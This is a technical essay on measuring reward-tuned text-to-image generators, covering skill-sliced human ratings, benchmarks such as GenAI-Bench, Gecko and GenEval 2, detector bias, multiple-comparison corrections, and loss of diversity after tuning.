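Suppose raters must choose between an image from the tuned model and one from the base model. They choose the tuned model's image in 60% of comparisons for nine tenths of the prompts and in 30% for the rest.

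| Prompts | Share of the suite | Tuned model preferred | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most prompts | 90% | 60% | 54 points |
| The rest | 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| All | 100% | 57% | 57 points |

People preferred the tuned model 57% of the time overall. The gain was modest on most prompts, but on the remaining tenth, people chose the base model 70% of the time. Adding raters would make the 57% more precise but wouldn't reveal this weakness. The weak slice could grow to a third of the suite before the overall rate fell to 50%.

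The weights come from the suite, not from the generator's future users. If the weak slice consists of prompts with a negation, a designer who uses negation in half of her requests would prefer the tuned model only 45% of the time.

The public Flow-GRPO models showed a similar pattern, although the scoring was automatic. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and checked them with GenEval's detector. The base model was right in 51% of images, the version tuned with a penalty in 91%, and the version tuned without one in 92%. The version without the penalty scored more than 10 percentage points below the base model on ten prompts, while the version with it did so on one. For "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded 28% of the time, the version with the penalty 84%, and the version without it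 3%. Ten prompts out of 553 is not many, but the version with more of these losses has the slightly higher average.

The average for a whole suite can also be far from the result for every individual skill. Zhang and Liu calculated how many images the base model must generate to have the same chance of getting at least one right as the tuned model has with a single image. The answer was 31 for the whole suite, but between 4 and 10 for five of the six skills. For the sixth, position, even 128 images were not enough.

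### Where the tags come from

*GenAI-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced 1,600 prompts written by professional designers who use image generators in their work. Each prompt is tagged with every skill it requires, whereas PartiPrompts gives each prompt one challenge label. The basic skills cover objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The advanced ones are counting, comparison, negation, universality ("every chef is preparing a dish") and differentiation, which means giving objects of the same kind different properties. People verified more than 5,000 tags, or over three per prompt. The designers saw sample prompts from suites such as PartiPrompts and could use ChatGPT for ideas, so the prompts aren't entirely independent of older suites.

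*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* introduced a suite of 2,000 prompts, with a different tagging method for each half. For the resampled half, a language model tagged words in prompts from ten existing collections, and the researchers drew 1,000 prompts, favouring neglected skills. They acknowledge that automatic tags contain errors. One of the collections is DiffusionDB, so some of these prompts may be close to the preference data used to train ImageReward and HPSv2.

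For the controlled half, the researchers first defined 12 skills and 36 sub-skills. They then had a language model write many of the prompts to fit these skills, and checked the results by hand. For text rendering, for instance, they specified the length of the text and whether it should be English or gibberish. Choosing the skills first makes the tags more reliable but the prompts more artificial.

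Sub-skills matter because one skill tag can cover very different requests. "A grey vase" and "Text saying 'yellow' in blue letters" both count as colour, but all four generators in the Gecko study did noticeably worse on the second kind. But spreading 1,000 prompts over 36 sub-skills leaves only about 28 for each, and the researchers collected just 19 for negation.

The prompts under a tag can also be less varied than its name suggests. *GenAI-Bench* found that 40% of the 1,000 texture prompts in T2I-CompBench use the word "metallic". A good result on the texture prompts would therefore be weak evidence that a model can render fur or velvet.

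Tags can also apply to parts of a prompt. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) splits 4,000 prompts into elements and assigns each element to a category, so annotators can record which part of the request failed. This is useful when a prompt needs several skills, since a wrong colour doesn't count as a counting failure.

### What human ratings by skill have found

For GenAI-Bench, three annotators rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt. The table shows average ratings for three of the six image generators.

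| Skill | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Midjourney v6 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All basic prompts | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Universality | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comparison | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Negation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

DALL-E 3 leads Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 1.1 points on basic prompts but by only 0.1 on negation. A customer who mostly used prompts with negation, such as "a street without cars", would hardly notice that DALL-E 3 was much better overall.

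These generators come from different developers, so the table above isn't evidence about reward tuning. A second study by the same researchers is more relevant because it used rewards to select images. They generated nine images with DALL-E 3 for each of 800 of the prompts and had people rate every image. They then calculated the average human rating of the images that each reward model would have picked. The table below shows the change from a random pick. CLIPScore is CLIP's measure of the similarity between image and prompt.

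| Selected by | Basic, best of 3 | Basic, best of 9 | Advanced, best of 3 | Advanced, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| HPSv2 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| ImageReward | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| CLIPScore | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Human ratings | +0.26 | +0.38 | +0.41 | +0.69 |

Choosing from nine images instead of three optimizes the reward more strongly. With PickScore and HPSv2, the larger set helped slightly on basic prompts but not on advanced ones, and CLIPScore's picks on advanced prompts were worse than random ones. The last row shows that better images were available. However, most of these differences are a few hundredths of a point and could be noise. The pattern didn't appear with SDXL, where all four rewards improved on a random pick for both kinds of prompt. Raters judged only alignment, so they gave no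 credit for prettier images.

Negation looks like a particular weakness of preference rewards. *GenAI-Bench* reports how often each reward ranks two images the same way people do. PickScore's agreement was 58.2% on basic prompts and 47.9% on negation, and ImageReward's fell from 56.3% to 46.6%. The measure includes ties and compares images made for different prompts, which these rewards weren't trained to do, so these percentages probably understate the rewards' usefulness. The drop from basic prompts to negation is more informative, and is a good reason to include negation prompts when testing a generator tuned on either reward.

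In the Gecko study, people rated four generators, and the top-rated one differed between the two halves of the suite. With each of three rating methods, SDXL had the highest average on the resampled half, and Muse, a generator from Google, had the highest on the controlled half. With ratings on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1, SDXL averaged 0.68 to Muse's 0.61 on the resampled half and 0.60 to Muse's 0.63 on the controlled half.

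They then compared each pair of models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-prompt differences in rating by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. They counted a result as significant only at p < 0.001, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than once in a thousand tests if the models were equal. On the resampled half, only one of four rating methods, which now included side-by-side choices, still put SDXL significantly ahead of Muse.

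That result shows why averages alone shouldn't decide a winner. It doesn't prove the two models are equally good, since a test can miss a real difference. A threshold of 0.001 is also too strict for a study meant mainly to detect damage, because many real losses would not reach significance.

In Gecko, the overall average predicted most of the results by skill, which is an argument against slicing. Muse was best in nine to eleven of the 12 skills, depending on the rating method, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was worst in all of them. But these models were trained separately and differ in general ability. A tuned model starts as a copy of its base model and then changes in whatever ways raise one score, so there is more reason to expect uneven effects across skills.

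### When tags overlap

Tagging a prompt with every skill it tests avoids arbitrary labels, but the slices then share prompts, and damage to one skill can look like damage to another. Suppose 200 prompts have a counting tag and 60 of them also have a negation tag. The tuned model wins 55% of comparisons on the 140 prompts without negation and 25% on the 60 with it. Its win rate across all 200 is then 46%, so a problem with negation looks like a problem with counting.

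The simplest remedy is to report the 140 and the 60 separately. With many tags, a logistic regression does the same job more efficiently:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + …

p is the chance that a rater prefers the tuned model, and each t is 1 if the prompt has that tag and 0 otherwise. Each b estimates the effect of one tag with the others held fixed. If the tuned model also wins 55% on prompts with neither tag, the coefficient is 0 for counting and about −1.3 for negation.

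This version assumes that the effects add up. Unless the analyst adds a term for the combination, it would misdescribe a model that handles counting and negation separately but fails when a prompt combines them. If two tags almost always occur together, no analysis can separate their effects, and the study needs new prompts, ideally in pairs such as "a bookshelf" and "a bookshelf with no books".

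### Testing many slices

The more slices researchers test, the more likely they are to find a loss that isn't there. If the tuned and base models are equally good at everything, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss on any one slice. Across 12 independent skills, the chance of at least one false loss is 26%, and across 36 sub-skills it is 60%. False gains are just as likely. Overlapping tags make the tests partly dependent, which usually lowers these figures somewhat.

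The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 12 skills would need p < 0.0042. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the three smallest are 0.0020, 0.0043 and 0.0300, the first two are significant under Holm's method, but only the first is under Bonferroni. Gecko's threshold of 0.001 was strict enough without either method. It ran 48 tests (six pairs of models × four rating methods × two halves), which would produce about 0.05 false alarms in total, on average, if no models differed.

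Corrections fail if researchers choose the slices after seeing the results. If the tuned model did badly on two prompts with umbrellas, a researcher could define a slice called "weather accessories", and the model would look significantly worse on it only because the researcher chose the slice for its bad results. Vague tags allow a milder version of this, because an analyst can move a few doubtful prompts in or out of a slice. The tags should therefore be final before anyone looks at the images.

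Unexpected losses are still worth following up, because a missed loss reaches users, while a false alarm only leads to one more study. A sensible plan is to name a few slices in advance, such as negation for a PickScore-tuned model, and test those with a correction for multiple comparisons. Any other slice that looks bad is then a lead to test on new prompts for the same skill. As with the best of several checkpoints, the first result is probably partly luck, so even a real loss will usually shrink on the new prompts.

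A slice that shows no significant loss may also have too few prompts to reveal one. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to retag Gecko's prompts with every applicable skill, and so covered 18 skills with only 43 prompts. One generator scored 0.18 out of 1 on complex language and another scored 1. A gap that large is worth pursuing even if it rests on a handful of prompts, but a loss of ten points would be undetectable with so few. The number of prompts a slice needs depends on the smallest loss worth finding, as a later section explains.

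### Removing prompts that divide raters

Gecko tries to reduce noise by dropping prompts on which raters disagree. It keeps only prompts whose disagreement was less than half of the maximum for every model and all three rating methods, then removes any that all raters marked "unsure" on the five-point scale. This leaves 531 prompts from the resampled half and 725 from the controlled half.

Discarding nearly half of the prompts brought a modest benefit. In side-by-side comparisons on the resampled half, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, rose from 0.45 to 0.47. The rating methods also conflicted less often on which model was better, though the researchers note that the remaining prompts may be easier.

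In the resampled half, the prompts that raters disagreed on most averaged 173 characters, while those they agreed on most averaged 54. High-disagreement prompts tended to describe complex scenes, name particular products or places, or ask for text. High-agreement prompts included "five cats." and "a pink bottle." Filtering out prompts that divide raters therefore tends to remove the long and demanding ones, where a tuned generator may be most likely to have gotten worse.

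More seriously, disagreement between raters depends on the images as well as the prompt. Suppose three raters give the base model's image 5, 5 and 5, but give the tuned model's image 5, 3 and 2 because they differ over how much a distorted hand matters. The prompt is clear, and the tuned model's image caused the disagreement. A filter that removes prompts with high disagreement across both models' ratings could discard this prompt and, with it, evidence that tuning made the images worse.

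It is safer to have people judge whether prompts are clear before anyone generates images than to filter by agreement. Researchers who do filter by agreement can use ratings of images from a third model and report results with and without the filter.

Better questions can also reduce disagreement without dropping any prompts. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked annotators yes-or-no questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, 63% of the answers were "unsure". Showing three reference images alongside the generated one reduced this to 2.5%. Agreement on text rendering rose from 0.63 to 0.89 when annotators marked each word instead of judging the whole text right or wrong. Agreement on visible defects rose from 0.39 to 0.82 when annotators painted over the faulty areas instead of giving a score from 1 to 5.

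All six annotators had postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning, so ordinary raters might agree less. Painting over flaws also works better for local flaws, such as a warped hand, than for the oversaturated colours that preference rewards can produce, which affect the whole image. A study of tuned generators would therefore still need a question about overall fidelity.

### Reward-tuned generators rated by skill

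Few studies, if any, report human ratings by skill for both a reward-tuned generator and its base model. Human evaluations of tuned models usually give one overall result or one per prompt set. GenAI-Bench and Gecko report ratings by skill but compare different generators.

The most detailed skill-by-skill comparisons from 2026 rely mainly on automatic judges. Zhang and Liu scored more than 180,000 images with the detector that also supplied the reward, and they state that they did no human evaluation. The detector has clear faults. For "a purple bear", the base model drew a purple toy, and the detector rejected it as a teddy bear. The version tuned without a penalty drew an animal and passed every time. A person might well have accepted both, so part of the measured gain on colour prompts may reflect how the detector classifies bears.

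Bhatnagar had people confirm the cases where only one of the two models ever produced a correct image. The tuned model alone solved 20 prompts within 128 tries, but the base model solved 10 of those when given 1,024 tries. This is useful evidence about what tuning added, but not about fidelity. For text rendering, an automatic judge rated 57.5% of the tuned model's images correct and 32.8% of the base model's, but nobody checked the judge on that task.

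A specialised judge model could make results by skill much cheaper to obtain. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) uses one to score images on 56 detailed criteria, and the judge's ranking of generators has a correlation of 0.92 with that of human experts. But ranking whole generators is easier than detecting that one has become slightly worse at a single skill, and a judge might fail to detect the same flaws as the reward.

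Cost is probably not the main obstacle to a human study. *GenAI-Bench* collected over 80,000 ratings in about 800 hours, paying 12 dollars an hour. Rating alignment for one image from each of two models on all 1,600 prompts, with three raters per image, takes 9,600 ratings. At the same pace and pay, that would take about 95 hours and cost a little over 1,100 dollars. Adding a separate question about fidelity might double that.

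## Compositional prompts

A compositional prompt combines several requirements, as in "two green cups left of three red books". One wrong count, colour or position makes the whole image wrong. Preference models and detectors can both misjudge the result. A preference model gives one score to the whole image, so beautiful lighting can make up for a missing book. A detector checks only the cups and books, so an image of them looking plain on a grey background gets a full score.

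Bhatnagar tested how well each kind of reward picks out correct images. An untuned generator drew 16 images for each of 258 compositional prompts, and two automatic judges decided which were correct. A random image was correct 27.2% of the time. Selecting one of the 16 with PickScore raised this only to 31.7%, although 67.0% of the prompts had at least one correct image. A detector reward did better, at 43.2%, but it also missed many correct images.

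### What GenEval and T2I-CompBench check

The detector reward in that comparison comes from *GenEval* (2023), which was originally a benchmark. Its 553 prompts fall into six groups: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, one object's colour, the relative position of two objects, and two objects with a colour each. The objects come from COCO, and the prompts follow the templates described earlier.

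An object detector trained on COCO photos finds and counts the objects. To check a colour, the software masks the background around an object and uses CLIP to choose the closest colour name. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the two objects' bounding boxes and limits how far the boxes may overlap.

These rules reject some correct images. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two boxes overlap heavily. Background that shows through an object with holes can also cause errors in the colour check. A generator tuned on this reward would therefore score higher by drawing objects with clear gaps between them, whether or not people prefer that layout.

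The checks worked fairly well on the generators of 2023. *GenEval* reports that they agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%.

T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, covers shapes and textures as well as colours and positions. It scores images with detectors and image–text matching models. If a generator was tuned on GenEval's templates, T2I-CompBench's position prompts test a skill it was trained on, but in less familiar wording. The texture prompts test a skill which the reward did not measure.

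Some of its prompts don't describe a picture, though. Kamath and colleagues quote one, written by a language model, about how the "rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate", and a rater can't say whether an image matches it.

### How the templates became tuning prompts

GenEval is convenient for tuning because a template can produce thousands of prompts and software can score the results without human help. Flow-GRPO used GenEval's checks as the reward on prompts in the same style. The public DiffusionNFT model was trained on the same tuning prompts, with the GenEval reward and four others. For these models, a GenEval score measures performance on prompts that closely resemble the tuning prompts, using the same checks that served as a reward during tuning.

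Small details of the reward code can affect the apparent gain. Bhatnagar noticed that Flow-GRPO's code swaps the red and blue channels of the images it gives the detector. With the channels swapped, the base model scores 0.651 on GenEval and the tuned model 0.933. With the official code, which has the channels in the right order, they score 0.680 and 0.935. The correction shrinks the gain from 28 points to about 25, mostly because the base model scores higher.

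### Drift away from human judgement

A detector that worked well on images from 2022 may not work well on images from 2025. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human annotations of images that eight generators made for the GenEval prompts. Three annotators answered separate yes-or-no questions about each image's match to the prompt and its quality, and the majority answer was used. The table shows how often images from five of the generators matched the original prompts.

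| Generator | GenEval's automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap between automatic scores and human judgements benchmark drift. For Gemini it reaches 17.7 points, far more than the gains of two or three points that papers often report. Qwen-Image scores six points higher than Gemini on the automatic metric, but people rate Gemini slightly higher. One cause is that tables in COCO photos usually have chairs or people around them, so the detector can fail to recognise a dining table shown alone in a newer generator's image.

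The gap between the checks' totals and people's totals probably understates how often they disagree, because wrong passes and wrong failures cancel. The totals for Stable Diffusion 2.1 differ by only about two points, but in 2023 the checks disagreed with people on roughly one in six images across the sources tested, including that generator.

Drift could exaggerate the benefits of reward tuning. If the detector misses many of a base model's correct images, tuning can raise the score by making objects easier for the detector to recognise. People would see no improvement, because those images were already correct. Kamath and colleagues didn't compare a tuned generator with its own base model, but Bhatnagar did, as described below.

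They also found that GenEval had become too easy. When given longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, each of the four strongest generators produced images that people judged correct at least 94.8% of the time. GenEval can therefore show little improvement in a strong generator, but it can still detect a decline if people do the scoring.

### GenEval 2

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts built from units that Kamath and colleagues call atoms. An atom is one object, count, attribute or relation, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms. The set includes 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten. Half of the 40 objects come from COCO, counts go up to seven, and the prompts add materials, patterns, depth ("behind") and actions ("chasing"). For a generator tuned on GenEval, the small counts and the left and right positions are close to the tuning prompts, while the materials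 and actions are new.

Annotators marked which atoms each image got right. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, with 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of that difference arises because a whole prompt succeeds only if every atom is right. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of success, a three-atom prompt would succeed 62% of the time (0.853³) and a ten-atom prompt 20% of the time, with an average of 38% over all eight prompt lengths. Actual success on the longest prompts was close to zero, so the atoms in a long prompt are probably harder to get right together.

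A study of a tuned generator should score atoms as well as whole prompts, because a low whole-prompt score leaves little room for a decline to show. Without rewriting, Stable Diffusion 3.5 large got 14.3% of whole prompts right and 67.8% of atoms.

GenEval 2 also has an automatic score, Soft-TIFA. A multimodal language model answers one question per atom, and the software averages the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. For whole prompts it uses the geometric mean:

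score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose an image clearly gets three atoms right, each with a probability of 0.95, and one wrong, with a probability of 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.73 and the geometric mean is 0.46, although a person would mark the image wrong. The geometric mean ranks images well, with an AUROC of 0.945 against human judgement, but it doesn't measure the share of images that are correct. Without rewriting, Gemini scored 44.6% by the geometric mean and 31.0% by human judgement.

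Papers don't always make this distinction. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly checks and edits an image without retraining the generator. It reports a rise in "prompt-level accuracy" on GenEval 2 from 34.16% to 71.46%. Both figures are geometric means, so 71.46% doesn't mean that people would judge 71 out of 100 images correct.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which tunes generators, sensibly checks its GenEval 2 results with a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, as well as the official one, Qwen3-VL-8B. The check is only partly independent because, as Bhatnagar notes, InternVL3.5 contains a language model from the same Qwen3 family. The paper also estimates that, with one image per prompt, random seed variation alone moves a score by about 1.3 points for SD3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein, so a gain of a point or two could easily be noise.

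### A human test on 398 unseen prompts

Bhatnagar's study is the most thorough human test of a GenEval-tuned generator on new compositional prompts. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public Flow-GRPO version, which Liu and colleagues tuned with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

None of the 398 test prompts appears among the tuning prompts. In 258 of the test prompts, objects that the reward can recognise are combined in harder ways than in the tuning prompts, for example "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use GenEval's six prompt types with 52 objects that its detector can't recognise, such as crowns and sunflowers.

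Three people who weren't authors labelled the images. For each image, they saw a short list of statements, such as "the laptop is green", and the image was correct only if every statement was true. They couldn't see which model had made it. One labeller tried to guess the model for 48 images and got 20 right, which is no better than chance. The two labellers who labelled most of the images agreed on 98 of 100 shared images in the first check.

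In the simplest comparison, people judged one random image from each model and found the base model's correct for 58.0% of prompts and the tuned model's for 79.1%. The automatic rule, which required both a detector and a multimodal language model to accept an image, gave 41.2% and 68.0%. Tuning therefore produced a large gain in alignment that people could see, though the automatic rule overstated it by about six points.

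Most of Bhatnagar's study examines how many images the base model must generate to match one image from the tuned model. Bhatnagar fixed the main test before generating any test images. In that test, the base model generated 16 images, a multimodal language model picked one, and Bhatnagar compared it with a single tuned image. By the automatic rule, the picked image was correct 9.3 points less often (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Human raters found a gap of 5.5 points in a first check, which Bhatnagar added after seeing the automatic results, and 6.5 points in a second check, which was planned before its images were generated.

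These averages combine very different results. The table gives the share of images that people found correct in each check.

| Prompts | Number | Best of 16 base images, first / second check | One tuned image, first / second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects: five of one object | 18 | 39% / 56% | 39% / 61% |
| Known objects: counts of two objects | 60 | 37% / 33% | 18% / 15% |
| Known objects: three objects | 60 | 85% / 85% | 85% / 85% |
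| Known objects: three colours | 60 | 72% / 72% | 78% / 80% |
| Known objects: colour and position | 60 | 48% / 50% | 85% / 88% |
| New objects: position | 19 | 53% / 53% | 89% / 95% |
| New objects: all other types | 121 | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% |

On the 79 position prompts, the tuned model led by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second. On the other 319, the picked base images were about two points ahead, which could be chance. The overall gap therefore depends on the share of position prompts, which is a fifth in this suite. If it were half, the first check's gap would grow from 5.5 points to about 17.

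The base model rarely puts objects in the right places, so generating more images helps little. In a third check, a person looked through up to eight base images per position prompt and found a correct one for 52% of the prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%. For prompts without a position, three base images were enough to match one tuned image. One person judged each prompt's base images in succession, which may have favoured the base model. If so, the check understates the tuned model's advantage on position prompts.

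Tuning seems to have changed how the generator lays out a scene. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts with large gains and switched models partway through the 40 denoising steps. When the tuned model did the first eight steps and the base model did the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, 30% remained. The early steps determine the coarse structure of an image, which fits the large gains on position. However, automatic judges rather than people scored this experiment.

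On prompts that specified counts of two different objects, the tuned model succeeded less than a fifth of the time, about half as often as the best of 16 images from the base model. Its tuning prompts specified a count of only one kind of object, which may be why, but Bhatnagar didn't test this.

### Did the gain reach objects the reward cannot recognise?

The tuned model did well on new objects such as crowns and sunflowers. By the automatic rule, tuning raised the share of correct images from 67.1% to 92.8% for new objects and from 27.2% to 54.6% for known ones. The two sets can't be compared directly because the new-object prompts mostly ask for simpler things, which also explains their higher starting point. Still, a generator that had only learned to trick the detector on its 80 known objects would probably not improve this much on new ones.

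In the human checks, the tuned model's entire lead over the best of 16 on new objects came from the 19 position prompts. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the one from the 60 position prompts for known objects. Tuning apparently taught the model something about "left of" that transfers to objects it was never rewarded for drawing.

A second public version, tuned without the penalty, scores almost the same as the first on GenEval's own prompts but worse on these 398. The automatic rule found 58.1% of its images correct, compared with 68.5% for the version with the penalty. The version without the penalty kept most of its advantage on positions and lost mainly on the other prompts. The runs may also have differed in length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, and nobody labelled these images by hand. Still, the result suggests that harder compositions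 can reveal a difference that the original benchmark misses.

### Why detectors favour the tuned model

Different automatic judges gave different verdicts on the same images. The table covers the first human check, in which people found the tuned model 5.5 points ahead.

| Judge | Tuned model's lead | Correct images accepted, base / tuned | Wrong images accepted, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10.8 points | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
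| Multimodal language model | −0.5 points | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The detector missed about a fifth of the base model's correct images but only a tenth of the tuned model's. The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. If people find a share c of a model's images correct, and the judge accepts a share s of correct images and f of wrong ones, the automatic score is

score = c · s + (1 − c) · f

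Suppose two models are equally good, both with c = 0.70. With the detector's error rates, the base model scores 0.59 and the tuned model 0.66, so the tuned model appears to lead by more than six points when the two are equal.

GenEval's own reward was even more biased. On the known-object prompts in the first check, it accepted 61.8% of correct images from the base model and 85.6% of correct images from the tuned model. By its scores, the tuned model led by 16.7 points, compared with 5.8 points when people judged the images.

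Most of the unevenness came from colour checks. Bhatnagar used a different detector from the one in the reward, but the same CLIP colour classifier. Replacing that classifier with one trained elsewhere reduced the bias in one check but barely changed it in the other. The tuned model may have learned to use colours that any such classifier can easily identify, though Bhatnagar didn't test this. A new detector can therefore still be biased even if it wasn't used in tuning.

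The multimodal language model erred in the other direction because a similar model had picked the base images. Any wrong image that model picked from 16 candidates probably contained a mistake that such models overlook. Two more multimodal judges, one from another family and one four times as large, were lenient in the same way. Human labels are especially important when the outputs on one side of a comparison were selected automatically.

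### Giving the base model unlimited tries

In the concurrent study *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) take a similar approach but score images with the same metric that selects them, rather than with a separate judge. They compare tuned versions of SD3.5 Medium with best-of-N selection from the base model on held-out prompts. According to Bhatnagar, they find that the gains from tuning shrink or reverse when N is large.

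Bhatnagar gets a partly similar result with that kind of picker. It takes about 7.5 images from the base model to match one from the tuned model by the automatic rule. When both models generate the same number of images, the tuned model's lead shrinks from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, but it doesn't reverse.

People rated the images chosen by such a picker less highly. Its choice from eight base images scored 9.3 points below a single tuned image, and its choice from 32 scored 4.8 points below. If a picker shares the judge's mistakes, each extra image gives it another chance to find a bad one that the judge will accept. A metric that wrongly accepts 2% of bad images at random will accept at least one of 128 bad images 92% of the time. In practice the metric's mistakes cluster on certain prompts, so the effect is smaller, but about one in five of the picker's accepted choices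 on position prompts was wrong. Such mistakes could explain some of the reversal that Wang and Ying report, and human checks of the selected images would show whether they do.

### Correct images can still be worse images

Bhatnagar's labellers judged only whether an image matched its prompt, so their results can't rule out overoptimisation that flattens textures or empties backgrounds. Both models scored about 5.4 out of 10 on an automatic aesthetic measure, but this is weak reassurance because Hong and colleagues found that such scores can miss visible defects. The labellers were already looking at every image, and asking them one more question about fidelity would have given much better evidence.

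The prompts also keep GenEval's wording. The tuned model may follow "a crown right of a sunflower" correctly because it was tuned on thousands of sentences built that way. *PromptRL* reports that rewording prompts lowered the Flow-GRPO model's GenEval score. A follow-up could rewrite the 79 position prompts in ordinary language, such as "the sunflower has a crown to its right", and have people judge one image from each model for each version of each prompt, or 316 images in total. If the tuned model still led on the rewritten prompts, that would be good evidence that tuning improved how the generator handles positions in general, not just in GenEval's template.

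## Rare concepts and loss of diversity

Papers often use "lost diversity" for two different failures of tuned generators. A generator may no longer draw something uncommon, such as a pangolin or a woodcut, when a prompt asks for it. It may also draw nearly the same picture whenever a prompt leaves room for choice. Either failure can occur without the other. For example, a model might draw pangolins well but always on the same log, or it might draw a wide variety of dogs but fail to draw a pangolin.

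Loss of variety also comes in two forms, so a full study needs three comparisons.

| Question | Prompts | What raters compare |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model still draw uncommon things? | Name a rare object, style or combination | Each image with its prompt |
| Does one prompt still give varied images? | Leave a lot open, such as "a rabbit" | Sets of images for the same prompt |
| Do different prompts still give different images? | Many subjects and styles | Sets of images for different prompts |

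### Why tuning narrows the output

Jena and colleagues proved that if the only goal is the highest possible average reward, the ideal generator produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt, or several images if they tie. Shifting probability from any lower-scoring image to a top-scoring one always raises the average. The proof applies to every reward that scores images one at a time, including a perfect model of human taste. Jena and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, which is a loose use of the term because the proof implies a loss of variety, not that people will like the images less. Real tuning stops well short of this limit, but they still saw a severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights.

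A penalty for moving away from the base model softens the effect. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the theoretical result for two possible images, A and B:

tuned odds of A over B = base odds × exp[(reward of A − reward of B) / β]

Here β is the penalty strength. The formula also applies to two styles if all images in the same style earn the same reward. Suppose a prompt asks for a woodcut of a lighthouse. The base model draws a woodcut 80% of the time and a glossy digital painting 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the glossy painting 0.1 higher.

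| Model | Share of glossy paintings |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20% |
| Tuned, β = 0.10 | 40% |
| Tuned, β = 0.05 | 65% |
| Tuned, β = 0.02 | 97% |

The base model is less reliable on uncommon requests, so they are at a disadvantage before tuning begins. If the base model had drawn a woodcut only half the time, the glossy share at β = 0.05 would be 88% instead of 65%.

The reward model may not score the woodcut higher even though the prompt asked for one. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows an oily, over-rendered image that got a high score from HPS-v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, even though the prompt asked for minimalism. And if no tuning prompt asks for a woodcut, the model is never rewarded for making one. A model tuned on portraits and fantasy scenes can learn to make everything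 glossy, including woodcuts. Similarly, Jena and colleagues noticed that their tuned models drew cartoonish pictures even for prompts that asked for photos.

A study with one image per prompt can't detect a loss of variety within a prompt. Suppose the base model's eight images for "a portrait of a doctor" show eight different people, and the tuned model's eight all show the same man. A rater who sees only one image from each model can't notice the repetition, and may well prefer the tuned model's image.

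One image is also weak evidence about a single rare concept. If the base model draws a pangolin correctly 70% of the time and the tuned model 50%, a single image from each will make the tuned model look at least as good 65% of the time.

### Variety within one prompt

Jena and colleagues ran an early human study of this problem in 2024. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, then compared ordinary sampling from the tuned models with their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG). AIG uses mostly the base model in the early denoising steps and mostly the tuned model in the later ones.

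For each of 40 complex prompts from PartiPrompts, the researchers generated 50 images with each method, using the same starting noise for both methods. A web page showed nine randomly chosen images from each method side by side. The 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes on diversity, quality and alignment, with ties allowed. They judged the AIG images more varied and of higher quality, with no loss of alignment. The result held for both generators and both rewards, and it changed little when each participant was given equal weight.

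Picking a new set of nine each time is a good design because no single lucky set decides the result. But the base model wasn't among the options, so the votes don't measure how much variety tuning had removed or how much AIG restored. Raters who judge quality from a grid may also favor variety without meaning to.

AIG may have a drawback that these prompts didn't reveal. It relies on the base model in the early steps. When Bhatnagar switched models partway through, those steps accounted for most of the tuned model's gain, so AIG could restore variety but lose much of what the model learned about layout during tuning. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for spatial relations and counts.

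They also looked for an automatic measure of variety. The usual Fréchet Inception Distance compares both the average and the spread of image features, so it penalises a model that changes its style but stays varied. Their alternative compares only the spread:

distance = Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)²

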